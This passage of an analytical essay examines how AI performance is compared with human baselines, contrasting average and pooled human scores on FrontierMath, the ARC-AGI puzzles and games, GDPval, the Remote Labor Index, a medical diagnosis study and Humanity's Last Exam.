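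Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two claims about people. One is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, from planning to fine motor work. The other, the learning view, is that human intelligence can specialize in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider the learning view closer to the truth but still wrong. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player ever but isn't good at chess compared with the best computers. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution.

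LeCun, a co-author of that paper, had already said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis replies that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis concedes that any practical system has to specialize to some degree. But he describes brains as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any computation, so in theory a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

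Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused having a skill with being able to learn it, because people can neither do everything nor learn to do everything. A real person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's argument applies equally to a twenty-year-old laptop, which is also a Turing machine if it has unlimited time and memory. Nobody thinks the laptop could learn to be a surgeon, but the school-leaver could within a dozen years. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can't learn most of the functions a mathematician could define. That has no bearing on whether people can learn most human jobs, which is what matters here because the usual definition of AGI covers only tasks that humans can do.

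The alternative that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, relies on a comparison with people more than they admit. Such a system must be able to learn to outdo humans at human tasks and adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and they object to tying benchmarks to human performance. But to know whether an AI has exceeded humans at a task, you need to know how well humans do it. If "humans" includes the best ones, the AI has to be able to learn to surpass the best people in every field, although it never has to hold all those skills at once.

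### The switchboard

Suppose a switchboard connects a thousand narrow programs, each as good as the best specialist in one field, and sends each question to the right program. Someone who tested it in all thousand fields would find that it meets the composite standard. But if a new field appeared, such as maintaining a kind of battery invented last month, the switchboard would have no program for answering questions about it.

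If only present skills count, the switchboard's inability to maintain the battery is a small failure. Almost nobody else can maintain it on the first day either, and the switchboard still outperforms every person in 1,000 of 1,001 fields. Under the individual standard, a bigger problem would be the list's omission of an ordinary ability, such as remembering last week's conversation.

The new field matters much more if generality means the ability to learn. After a month's training, an ordinary technician can maintain the battery, while the switchboard is no better at it than before. On Chollet's account, the switchboard has enormous skill but cannot acquire more. Engineers could add program 1,001, but they would have done the learning.

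But suppose one of the thousand programs can write new expert programs from manuals and worked examples. The switchboard as a whole can then learn, so having narrow parts is no longer a good reason to deny that it is general. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some seemingly general AI models already send each query to specialized subsets of their own parameters.

In his lecture, Nilsson asked whether some combination of skills such as game playing, theorem proving and speech recognition would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open. He had suggested a possible answer thirteen years earlier in *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995), where he expected researchers to build programs with general, humanlike competence that would use specialized programs as tools, much as people do. A technician at the switchboard would be a combination of this kind, and when the new battery arrived,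 she would learn about it from the manual.

Yampolskiy is more optimistic about collections. He writes that if developers integrated the narrow abilities that machines had in 2020 into one agent, it would outperform any person on average across all possible domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He also writes that the no-free-lunch theorems would not apply to an AI that could choose among many algorithms. But choosing helps only if the collection already contains a suitable algorithm, and it contains none for the new battery.

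How much this matters depends on how quickly work changes. If new kinds of work replaced 2% of the remaining old kinds each year, a fixed switchboard that covered everything today would cover about 82% of work in ten years and 67% in twenty. A one-week test would not detect this decline.

If the thousand programs were replaced with a thousand copies of one model, each trained in a different field, the copies could give exactly the same answers as the switchboard on the listed fields. But when the battery appears, someone can train another copy. The copies resemble a human population, in which people with a similar capacity to learn divide the trades among themselves. Together the copies meet the composite standard, and the original model meets the learning standard, even if the copy trained in law lacks medical knowledge.

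Copies also avoid the limit of a human lifetime. A thousand five-year courses would take one learner 5,000 years, but a thousand copies could take them at the same time. Yampolskiy notes that AI could, at least in theory, combine what many learners know in one system, whereas one person's abilities don't transfer easily to another.

The less help each copy needs to learn a new field, the more credit the original model deserves. If every field takes a team of engineers, a custom dataset and months of work, the model is not much better than a switchboard whose parts are easy to make. People need help too. A medical student depends on lecturers, textbooks and patients for years. The fair comparison is how much teaching and practice a model and a person each need to reach the same level from the same starting point, which is close to what Chollet's definition measures.

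### Do current models keep what they learn?

The copies in this example learn during training, before anyone puts them to work. People also learn on the job, and AI seems to be much weaker at that. A large language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can use what you taught it earlier only if it can still read the conversation or notes about it.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Bouchard (2025) reports that Hassabis has named continual learning as one of the breakthroughs still needed for AGI. Bouchard explains this as learning in every new moment, as people do, instead of every few months in a new training run. He also quotes a January 2025 interview in which Hassabis listed long-term memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning among the missing abilities. A year later, Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere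 near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

In his reply to LeCun in December 2025, Hassabis had described AI foundation models, like brains, as approximate Turing machines. The two claims are consistent, because a system that could learn anything with unlimited time may still be unable to learn a new job within days. His view deserves some weight, since the head of an AI company has little reason to understate its progress. But it is an opinion, and it predates the leading models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-5's ability to store long-term memories and gave it a zero, but that model dates from 2025.

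A direct test would be to teach an AI and a group of novices the same unfamiliar skill from the same materials, then examine them a day later and a month later. An AI that keeps good notes might do well on facts, such as a customer's name or a new rule about refunds. Notes may be less useful for skills that people pick up through practice, such as sensing that a client is about to back out of a deal. People who are good at this often can't explain how they do it, so it is unclear what the AI would write down.

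## Pooled human scores in mathematics and puzzle tests

Anyone who ran that test would still have to combine the novices' results into one human baseline, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the choice of novices. One common rule averages people's scores. Another counts a problem as solved if at least one person or team solved it. This pooled score is the composite standard with every problem treated as its own domain, and it is usually much higher than the average.

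### Forty mathematicians in eight teams

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, held a competition at MIT to find out how well people do on FrontierMath, its mathematics test. The test's 300 problems then ranged from upper-undergraduate difficulty to questions that even Fields Medalists find hard. About forty people took part, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and people with or working toward graduate degrees. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team.

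The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on FrontierMath, solved five, or 22%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the eight teams together solved eight, or about 35%. These included all five that the AI solved.

According to Epoch AI, neither human figure is quite right. Sixteen of the problems were advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had experts in all four fields. A team without a number theorist was unlikely to solve the advanced number theory problems, so the average understates what a team with all four kinds of expert could do.

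The pooled score, by contrast, overstates human performance because people get eight attempts at each problem and the AI gets only one. When several teams had the right expert, only one of them had to succeed. Pooling also relies on an answer key to pick out the correct answer. If eight teams submit eight different answers and one is correct, the pool gets full credit, even though the forty people might not have been able to agree on which answer to submit. Epoch AI puts the fair human figure for these 23 problems between the two, at around 20–30%.

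Missing experts explain only part of the gap between the average team's score and the pooled score. Eight of the problems needed no more than an undergraduate's background, so having a topologist on the team can't have mattered much on them. The average team solved about half of these problems, while all the teams together solved six, or 75%. On the other fifteen problems, the eight teams together solved only two.

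### Reweighting the result

The competition also contained a larger share of hard problems than FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI classed 17% of the competition's problems as undergraduate level (Tier 1), 13% as graduate level (Tier 2) and 70% as research level (Tier 3). In the full test, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. To estimate how the teams would have done on the full test, Epoch AI weighted their score in each tier by that tier's share of the full test.

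| | Average team | o4-mini-medium | All teams pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 competition problems | 19% | 22% | 35% |
| The eight that need least background | about 50% | about 50% | 75% |
| Reweighted to match the full test | about 30% | about 37% | 52% |

The reweighted figures depend heavily on very few problems. The percentages are based on four problems in Tier 1, three in Tier 2 and sixteen in Tier 3. After reweighting, the three Tier 2 problems make up 40% of the score, so each is worth more than 13 points, while each research-level problem in Tier 3 is worth 2.5. If just one team happened to see how to solve a Tier 2 problem, the pooled score rose by 13 points.

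Epoch AI itself doubts the adjustment, because the same weights give o4-mini-medium about 37%, but it scored only 19% on the full test. The Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition may have been easy for their tiers. If the human figures were too high by the same factor, they would fall from 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%. That correction is crude, since people and AI may not find the same problems easy, but it shows how little can be concluded from Epoch AI's range of 30–50% for the full test.

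The choice of problems also favored the humans. FrontierMath covers more fields than any mathematician can know well, so Epoch AI picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants. It wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, and thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full test if breadth counted. But the participants might have done better with more time. The AI took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favorite one.

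The result is out of date as a comparison with AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a near-perfect score for the model on the revised version of Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the competition, so AI is now ahead whether the forty people's score is taken as 19%, 35% or 52%. The competition is still worth knowing about because one set of answers rarely yields so many published estimates of the human level.

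### Puzzles that need no expertise

In mathematics, specialization explains some of the gap between average and pooled scores. It can't explain a gap on the ARC puzzles, which require a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry but no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

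In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants got five puzzles, so ten to twelve people worked on each one. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was correct. The puzzles are divided into a training set and a harder evaluation set.

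| | Training set: average | Training set: solved by at least one person | Evaluation set: average | Evaluation set: solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two attempts | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three attempts | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

On the evaluation set, the human level is 48% or 99%, depending on the scoring rule. Extra attempts raise the average by 16 points but the pooled score by only three, since ten people already make ten attempts between them. The averages are somewhat uncertain because many people dropped out. The evaluation average after three attempts could be from 56% to 69%, depending on how they would have done on the puzzles they skipped.

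The gap between the average and pooled scores comes from differences between people in skill, effort and luck. A third of those given evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. LeGris and colleagues caution that the average shows only how a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay. They regard the pooled score as a measure of competence, meaning whether any human can in principle solve the puzzles. It measures that well, but it combines the successes of different people on different puzzles.

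However, one very good puzzle solver can get close to the pooled score on these puzzles, which isn't true of law, medicine and programming together. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 88% with far more computing power. It probably did better than the typical internet worker and worse than those two people, although they didn't all attempt the same puzzles. Newer models have scored higher.

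### Testing more people

Suppose a share p of the population can solve a given problem. If n people chosen at random try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Unless p is 0 or 1, this chance rises with every person added. The expected pooled score on a test is the average of this chance over its problems.

On a hypothetical test, 50% of people can solve each problem in one half, and only 5% can solve each problem in the other half.

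| People tested | Average score to expect | Pooled score to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 27.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 27.5% | 99.7% |

The people in the table don't get any better, but a researcher with a budget for 100 testers would report a human level 30 points higher than one who could afford only ten. An AI that scored 85% would be superhuman in the smaller study and subhuman in the larger one.

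LeGris and colleagues make the same point about their own figure, which they expect would rise if 1,000 people tried each puzzle. For each of the ten puzzles that nobody solved, they claim only that nobody in a group of about ten people could solve it.

The pooled score rises more slowly when people solve the same problems. If each FrontierMath team had independently had a 19% chance on every problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of the problems. They solved 35%, because their roughly 35 correct answers covered only eight problems. It is impossible to tell from the competition whether more teams would have solved a few more problems or none.

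Pooling raises AI scores too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in the 32 runs. The second run added 5.4 points, while the last 16 runs together added only 1.5. Counting every run Epoch AI had on file, all the models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI recommends the single-run figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems. By the same logic, someone hiring one mathematician should look at an individual mathematician's score.

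The makers of the ARC tests have interpreted pooled scores differently depending on who took the test. In their 2020 contest for computer programs, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the entries pooled solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues took the 49% as a sign that almost half of the puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search, rather than as the level AI had reached. But when at least two people have solved each puzzle, ARC Prize's announcements give the human score as 100%. The makers treated the scores differently because they wanted to know whether people could solve the puzzles and whether the puzzles were too easy for programs. A comparison between humans and AI, however, should pool the scores on both sides or on neither.

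### A human score of 100% by construction

Chollet and colleagues used pooled human results to decide which puzzles to include in ARC-AGI-2. They tested 407 people in person and kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two of them solved at least part of it within two attempts. This rule guaranteed a human score of 100% by the same pooled measure.

The average score is usually given as 60%, but Chollet and colleagues report three different averages. People succeeded in 62% of attempts when candidate puzzles that were later rejected are included, and in 66% of attempts at the final puzzles. Averaging the success rates of individual puzzles gives 75%. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored about 85%, above all of these averages but below 100%. Participants' occupations, mathematical background and programming experience made no clear difference to their results, so specialization can't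 explain the gap here either.

Whether a puzzle passes the inclusion rule also depends on its number of testers, which ranged from two to ten. If only 10% of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is about 26%, so it will probably be rejected. With fifty testers, the chance is 97%. Using more testers per puzzle would therefore have let in more puzzles that nearly everyone fails, and the official human score would still have been 100%.

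### Whose performance counts as 100% in ARC-AGI-3

The newest ARC test replaces the static puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions, and each game has at least six levels. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure meant that at least two of about ten members of the public had finished each game. The AI figure measured efficiency, and The Decoder warned at the time that the two were not on the same scale.

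In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the AI needed, squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The score for an environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

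At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. Since April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it has been the median player. ARC Prize says it ranks only the people who completed the level, by how few actions they took, and picks the middle one, or the lower-ranked of the middle two if the number is even. With four or five finishers, that is the person in third place. The baseline player can differ from one level to the next.

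The median finisher's rank among all players therefore varies by environment. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments. All ten players finished r11l, so the baseline for its last level comes from the sixth-best player. Only two of twelve finished sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from the second-best player. In five of the 25 environments, only two or three people finished, so the median finisher on the last level is still the second-best player, as under the old rule.

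A typical participant does much worse than 100%. In the 342 recorded plays of the public environments, people finished 145 times, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the players finished.

ARC Prize reports completions but not an average human score, though the completions show how high that average could be. The environment re86 has eight levels, whose weights add up to 36. Five of its eleven players completed every level and could score up to 100%. Three completed six levels, which limits them to 21/36, or 58%. The other three completed at most two, which limits them to 8%. The average for all eleven could therefore be at most 64%, even if they played perfectly on the levels they completed. The same calculation for all 25 environments gives an average maximum of about 64%. The real average must be lower, because players lose points on completed levels when they use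 more actions than the baseline.

### The latest AI scores on ARC-AGI-3

When the test came out, the best AI score in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%, the figure mentioned earlier, with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are for the 55 semi-private environments, which are kept off the web for testing commercial models.

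A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to fit the context window. Memory alone can make a large difference, as OpenAI had argued in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retained an earlier model's reasoning and condensed its history.

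The human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapter brings the test closer to their conditions in this respect. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, so the 62.7% is more suitable for comparing different companies' models.

Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness is almost 40 points below the official human level. But it is close to the highest average that the participants could have had on the public environments, and ARC Prize made the private ones harder for both people and AI. So Astra probably did better than the typical participant even without the adapter. With the adapter, it also reached the official human level. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter.

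### The dispute over the baseline

The LessWrong user momom2 calls the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 while AI solves less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. momom2 objects that the baseline is the median of those who succeeded, and that the makers never analyze how many people solve an environment or whether the human average is anywhere near 100%. Squaring the efficiency then penalizes any performance below the baseline, and the cap on scores hides any performance far above it.

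ARC Prize had already accepted part of a similar complaint about the original baseline. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, so whether an AI matched the second-best human depended partly on luck. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median human to bring it closer to typical play. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer cancels out very good ones. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize stands by its core claim that at least two of about ten ordinary members of the public, and typically five or more, beat each environment.

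That claim is well supported, and it is striking, since the players had never seen these games and had no instructions. But it describes what some people can do, and momom2 is right that it doesn't give an ordinary person's score. The released plays now make it possible to calculate that score, at least for the public environments.

The change of baseline also removed one effect of sample size. The second-best result gets harder to match as the sample grows, while the median finisher's result stays roughly the same. The environment lp85 has 54 recorded plays and 15 finishers. If ARC Prize counted all of them, the baseline for the last level is now the eighth-best result, where the old rule would have used the second-best. Sample size still affects which environments are admitted, because two successes are easier to find among 54 people than among ten.

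## A different specialist for each task: office work and medicine

When researchers pool people's answers, the human score comes from whoever happened to solve each problem. Tests of professional work usually compare the AI with someone chosen in advance who does that kind of task for a living, such as a film editor on one task and a compliance officer on the next. The best-known example of this composite standard is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025.

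### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, *GDPval* selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer.

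Professionals from those occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the professional's finished product. Contributors needed at least four years of experience and a record of promotion and management, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience, so they were probably better than the median worker in their occupations, though not necessarily the best.

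The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabeled work by a person and by AI systems. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

Removing the labels didn't always hide who had produced a piece of work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the verdict on a single task depends a good deal on who grades it.

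In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's more recent announcements don't compare its models with professionals in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reports scores on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, based on blind pairwise comparisons of their work. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work over GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. The newest models would therefore probably score above 85% against the professionals, but the ratings don't show by how much.

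### What a score of 50% means

If two equally good professionals did the same task and graders never declared a tie, each would win half the time. If graders declared a tie in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and win or tie 55%. An AI that wins or ties 50% of comparisons is therefore slightly behind the professionals unless there are no ties.

Under the composite standard, a score of about 50% means that the AI is roughly level with an experienced specialist in each occupation, if its results are similar across occupations. Results varied in 2025, when the best models were close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. An AI could reach 50% overall by scoring 90% in 22 occupations and 10% in the other 22, where it would fail the composite standard. Each occupation has only five tasks, so a single task is worth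 20 percentage points, which makes it difficult to check occupations separately.

Some evidence suggests that AI improves across many tasks at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found mostly broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If this holds for GDPval, an average score hides less variation across tasks than it otherwise might.

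Under the individual standard, the same 50% would be far above what any one person could score. GDPval has no score for one person attempting all 44 occupations, but a rough estimate is easy. Suppose a social worker gets 50% in social work and 5% in each of the other 43 occupations, where she has no training. Her overall score is about 6%. Even if she managed 20% in the others, it would be only about 21%. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the first results, had a win rate of 12.5%, so it may already have been ahead of most individuals on these tasks.

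### What GDPval leaves out

The tasks are all office work that a person can finish alone at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and anything that requires personal data, specialized company software or communication with other people. A social worker spends much of her time talking to clients, so a test without conversation covers only part of her job.

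The requests also contain unusually complete instructions. To measure how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

The 220 scored tasks took professionals a median of five hours. The models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their results declined steadily as the tasks got longer.

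A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When professionals re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, with errors such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated roughly another quarter as unfit for use, and most of the rest as usable but weaker than the professional's work. An employer might prefer a worker who is slightly worse on average but doesn't make catastrophic mistakes.

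In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on GDPval and similar tests to rise along with AI's practical usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over whole digital professions.

### Whole freelance jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* uses larger pieces of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and obtained the original brief, input files and finished product. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

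Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them judge that its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate of six AI agents, succeeding on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found almost half of the AI products poor in quality and more than a third incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

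The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%. This score covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished. Counting the 22 untested projects as failures would lower the score to 14.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Import AI (2026) dates these results to July 2026, and newer models may have done better.

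GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare it with a specialist in each kind of work, so the choice of humans can't explain much of the gap, and differences in the tasks are the likelier explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include computer-aided design, animation and audio, whereas much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects also take longer, and a video or building plan with one serious flaw may be useless to the client.

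The freelancer whose work is the reference gets 100% by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse, so 16.1% does not mean 16.1% of what a human would score. Nobody seems to know how often the second freelancer's work would be worse, and 80% might be a very good score for a human. The freelancers may also have offered projects they were especially proud of.

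A single freelancer would probably also score low across all 240 projects. If the 23 categories were equally large and she succeeded on every project in her own category and none elsewhere, she would score 4.3%. Fable 5's 16.1% is equivalent to succeeding on every project in almost four categories. So an AI that fails on five projects out of six might still have a wider range than most of the people it is compared with. Mazeika and colleagues make their standard explicit by describing the remote economy as "an aggregate of diverse human specializations and skills", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated individual. Hendrycks is an author of both papers.

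The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than people at such work.

A newer test, Agents' Last Exam, checks whether the AI reaches a verifiable outcome in long professional workflows. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists pass rates of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra on tasks from 55 branches of industry. We can't tell whether 38.2% is above or below the human level under any standard without knowing how often a professional in each branch would pass.

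### Twenty-one doctors and Microsoft's diagnostic system

In medicine, the choice between one person and many specialists has practical consequences. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The system uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the others' work.

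The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. They can ask questions and order tests, and a separate language model answers from the full case report. If the report doesn't mention a test, the model invents a plausible result. When the doctor or AI commits to a diagnosis, another model grades it from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

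The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians, and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden while designing the system. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources, and asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

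| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores in the table are for all 304 cases, but MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 hidden ones. The best physician got 41% right, while GPT-4o, a much older model, got 49.3%.

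Nori and colleagues attribute the gap to how doctors divide their work. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so a doctor has to choose between a generalist's broad knowledge and a specialist's deep knowledge. They write that the leading models combine "the generalist's range with specialists' depth" and so significantly outperform individual physicians on complex cases.

### The objection to the baseline

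The doctors could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and call their physician results a first approximation. They prohibited searching because the published cases, with their answers, are online, and they chose generalists because the cases span many areas of medicine.

There is a good reason to prohibit searches, but it doesn't justify prohibiting textbooks or calls to colleagues. Access to either would probably have raised the physicians' scores. It is hard to guess by how much, though their scores could have risen a lot without closing the 60-point gap.

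The absence of specialists is a more serious problem, but how serious depends on the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the cases were split equally among ten specialties, and that a specialist solved 80% of the cases in her own field and 20% of the others. She would solve 26% of all the cases, slightly more than the generalists did. MAI-DxO, which solved 80% on a limited budget, would still beat her by 54 points, so Microsoft's claim that its system does better than individual physicians would still be true. But if each case went to the right specialist, the ten together would also solve 80%.

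Choosing the right specialist for each case is part of the diagnosis. The man in Argentina could go to a lung specialist or an infectious disease specialist. If researchers chose between them based on the published answer, they would be giving the specialist a hint that the AI didn't get. The fairest comparison with a hospital would therefore use a team, in which a generalist sees the patient first and decides whom to consult. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists", and leave the question open.

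We can't answer it from the published cases either, because each one was eventually diagnosed. The journal is presumably less likely to use an unsolved case as a teaching example, so we can't use the hospitals' 100% score on this set to estimate how often they fail on patients like these.

The set also contains no patients who turned out to be healthy or to have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. They don't know whether its advantage extends to everyday illnesses.

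*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, shows how to build a better baseline of specialists. The experts in its human baseline did not write the questions, and about three quarters of them hold doctorates. The researchers matched each expert's specialty to the subfields of the questions. The experts answered once from their own knowledge and again after reading the same background material as the models. Assigning questions by subfield doesn't reveal the answers here, because knowing an experiment's subfield doesn't tell an expert its outcome.

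### Does anyone score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of academic subjects. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organizers rejected any question that a leading AI could answer at the time, so the first scores were very low. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 8.3% for the best model at launch in early 2025 and 48.4% for the best in February 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 comparison of leading models includes scores as high as 65% for models that could use tools.

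Reports on the exam, including the Live Science article, often say that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. The article cites no study for this figure and doesn't say who took the test. The detailed results in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the exam, list scores by subject for eight models but none for people. The 90% figure seems to be an estimate that people now quote as a measurement, although its origin is unclear.

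*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recorded the scores and confidence of people who worked on some of the exam's questions with or without help from AI. The participants were novices, so the study can't show what experts score in their own fields.

GPQA, the graduate-level science test described earlier, gives some reason to doubt the 90%. Specialists scored only 65% on it in their own fields, and Humanity's Last Exam is meant to be harder. But its organizers selected questions that were hard for AI, and some of these may be easy for the right person. A question about an obscure ancient script may take a minute for one of the few people who can read it. The score depends on how narrowly "their own field" is defined. At the narrowest, each question would go to the person who wrote it, and the score would be close to 100% as long as the answer key is right.

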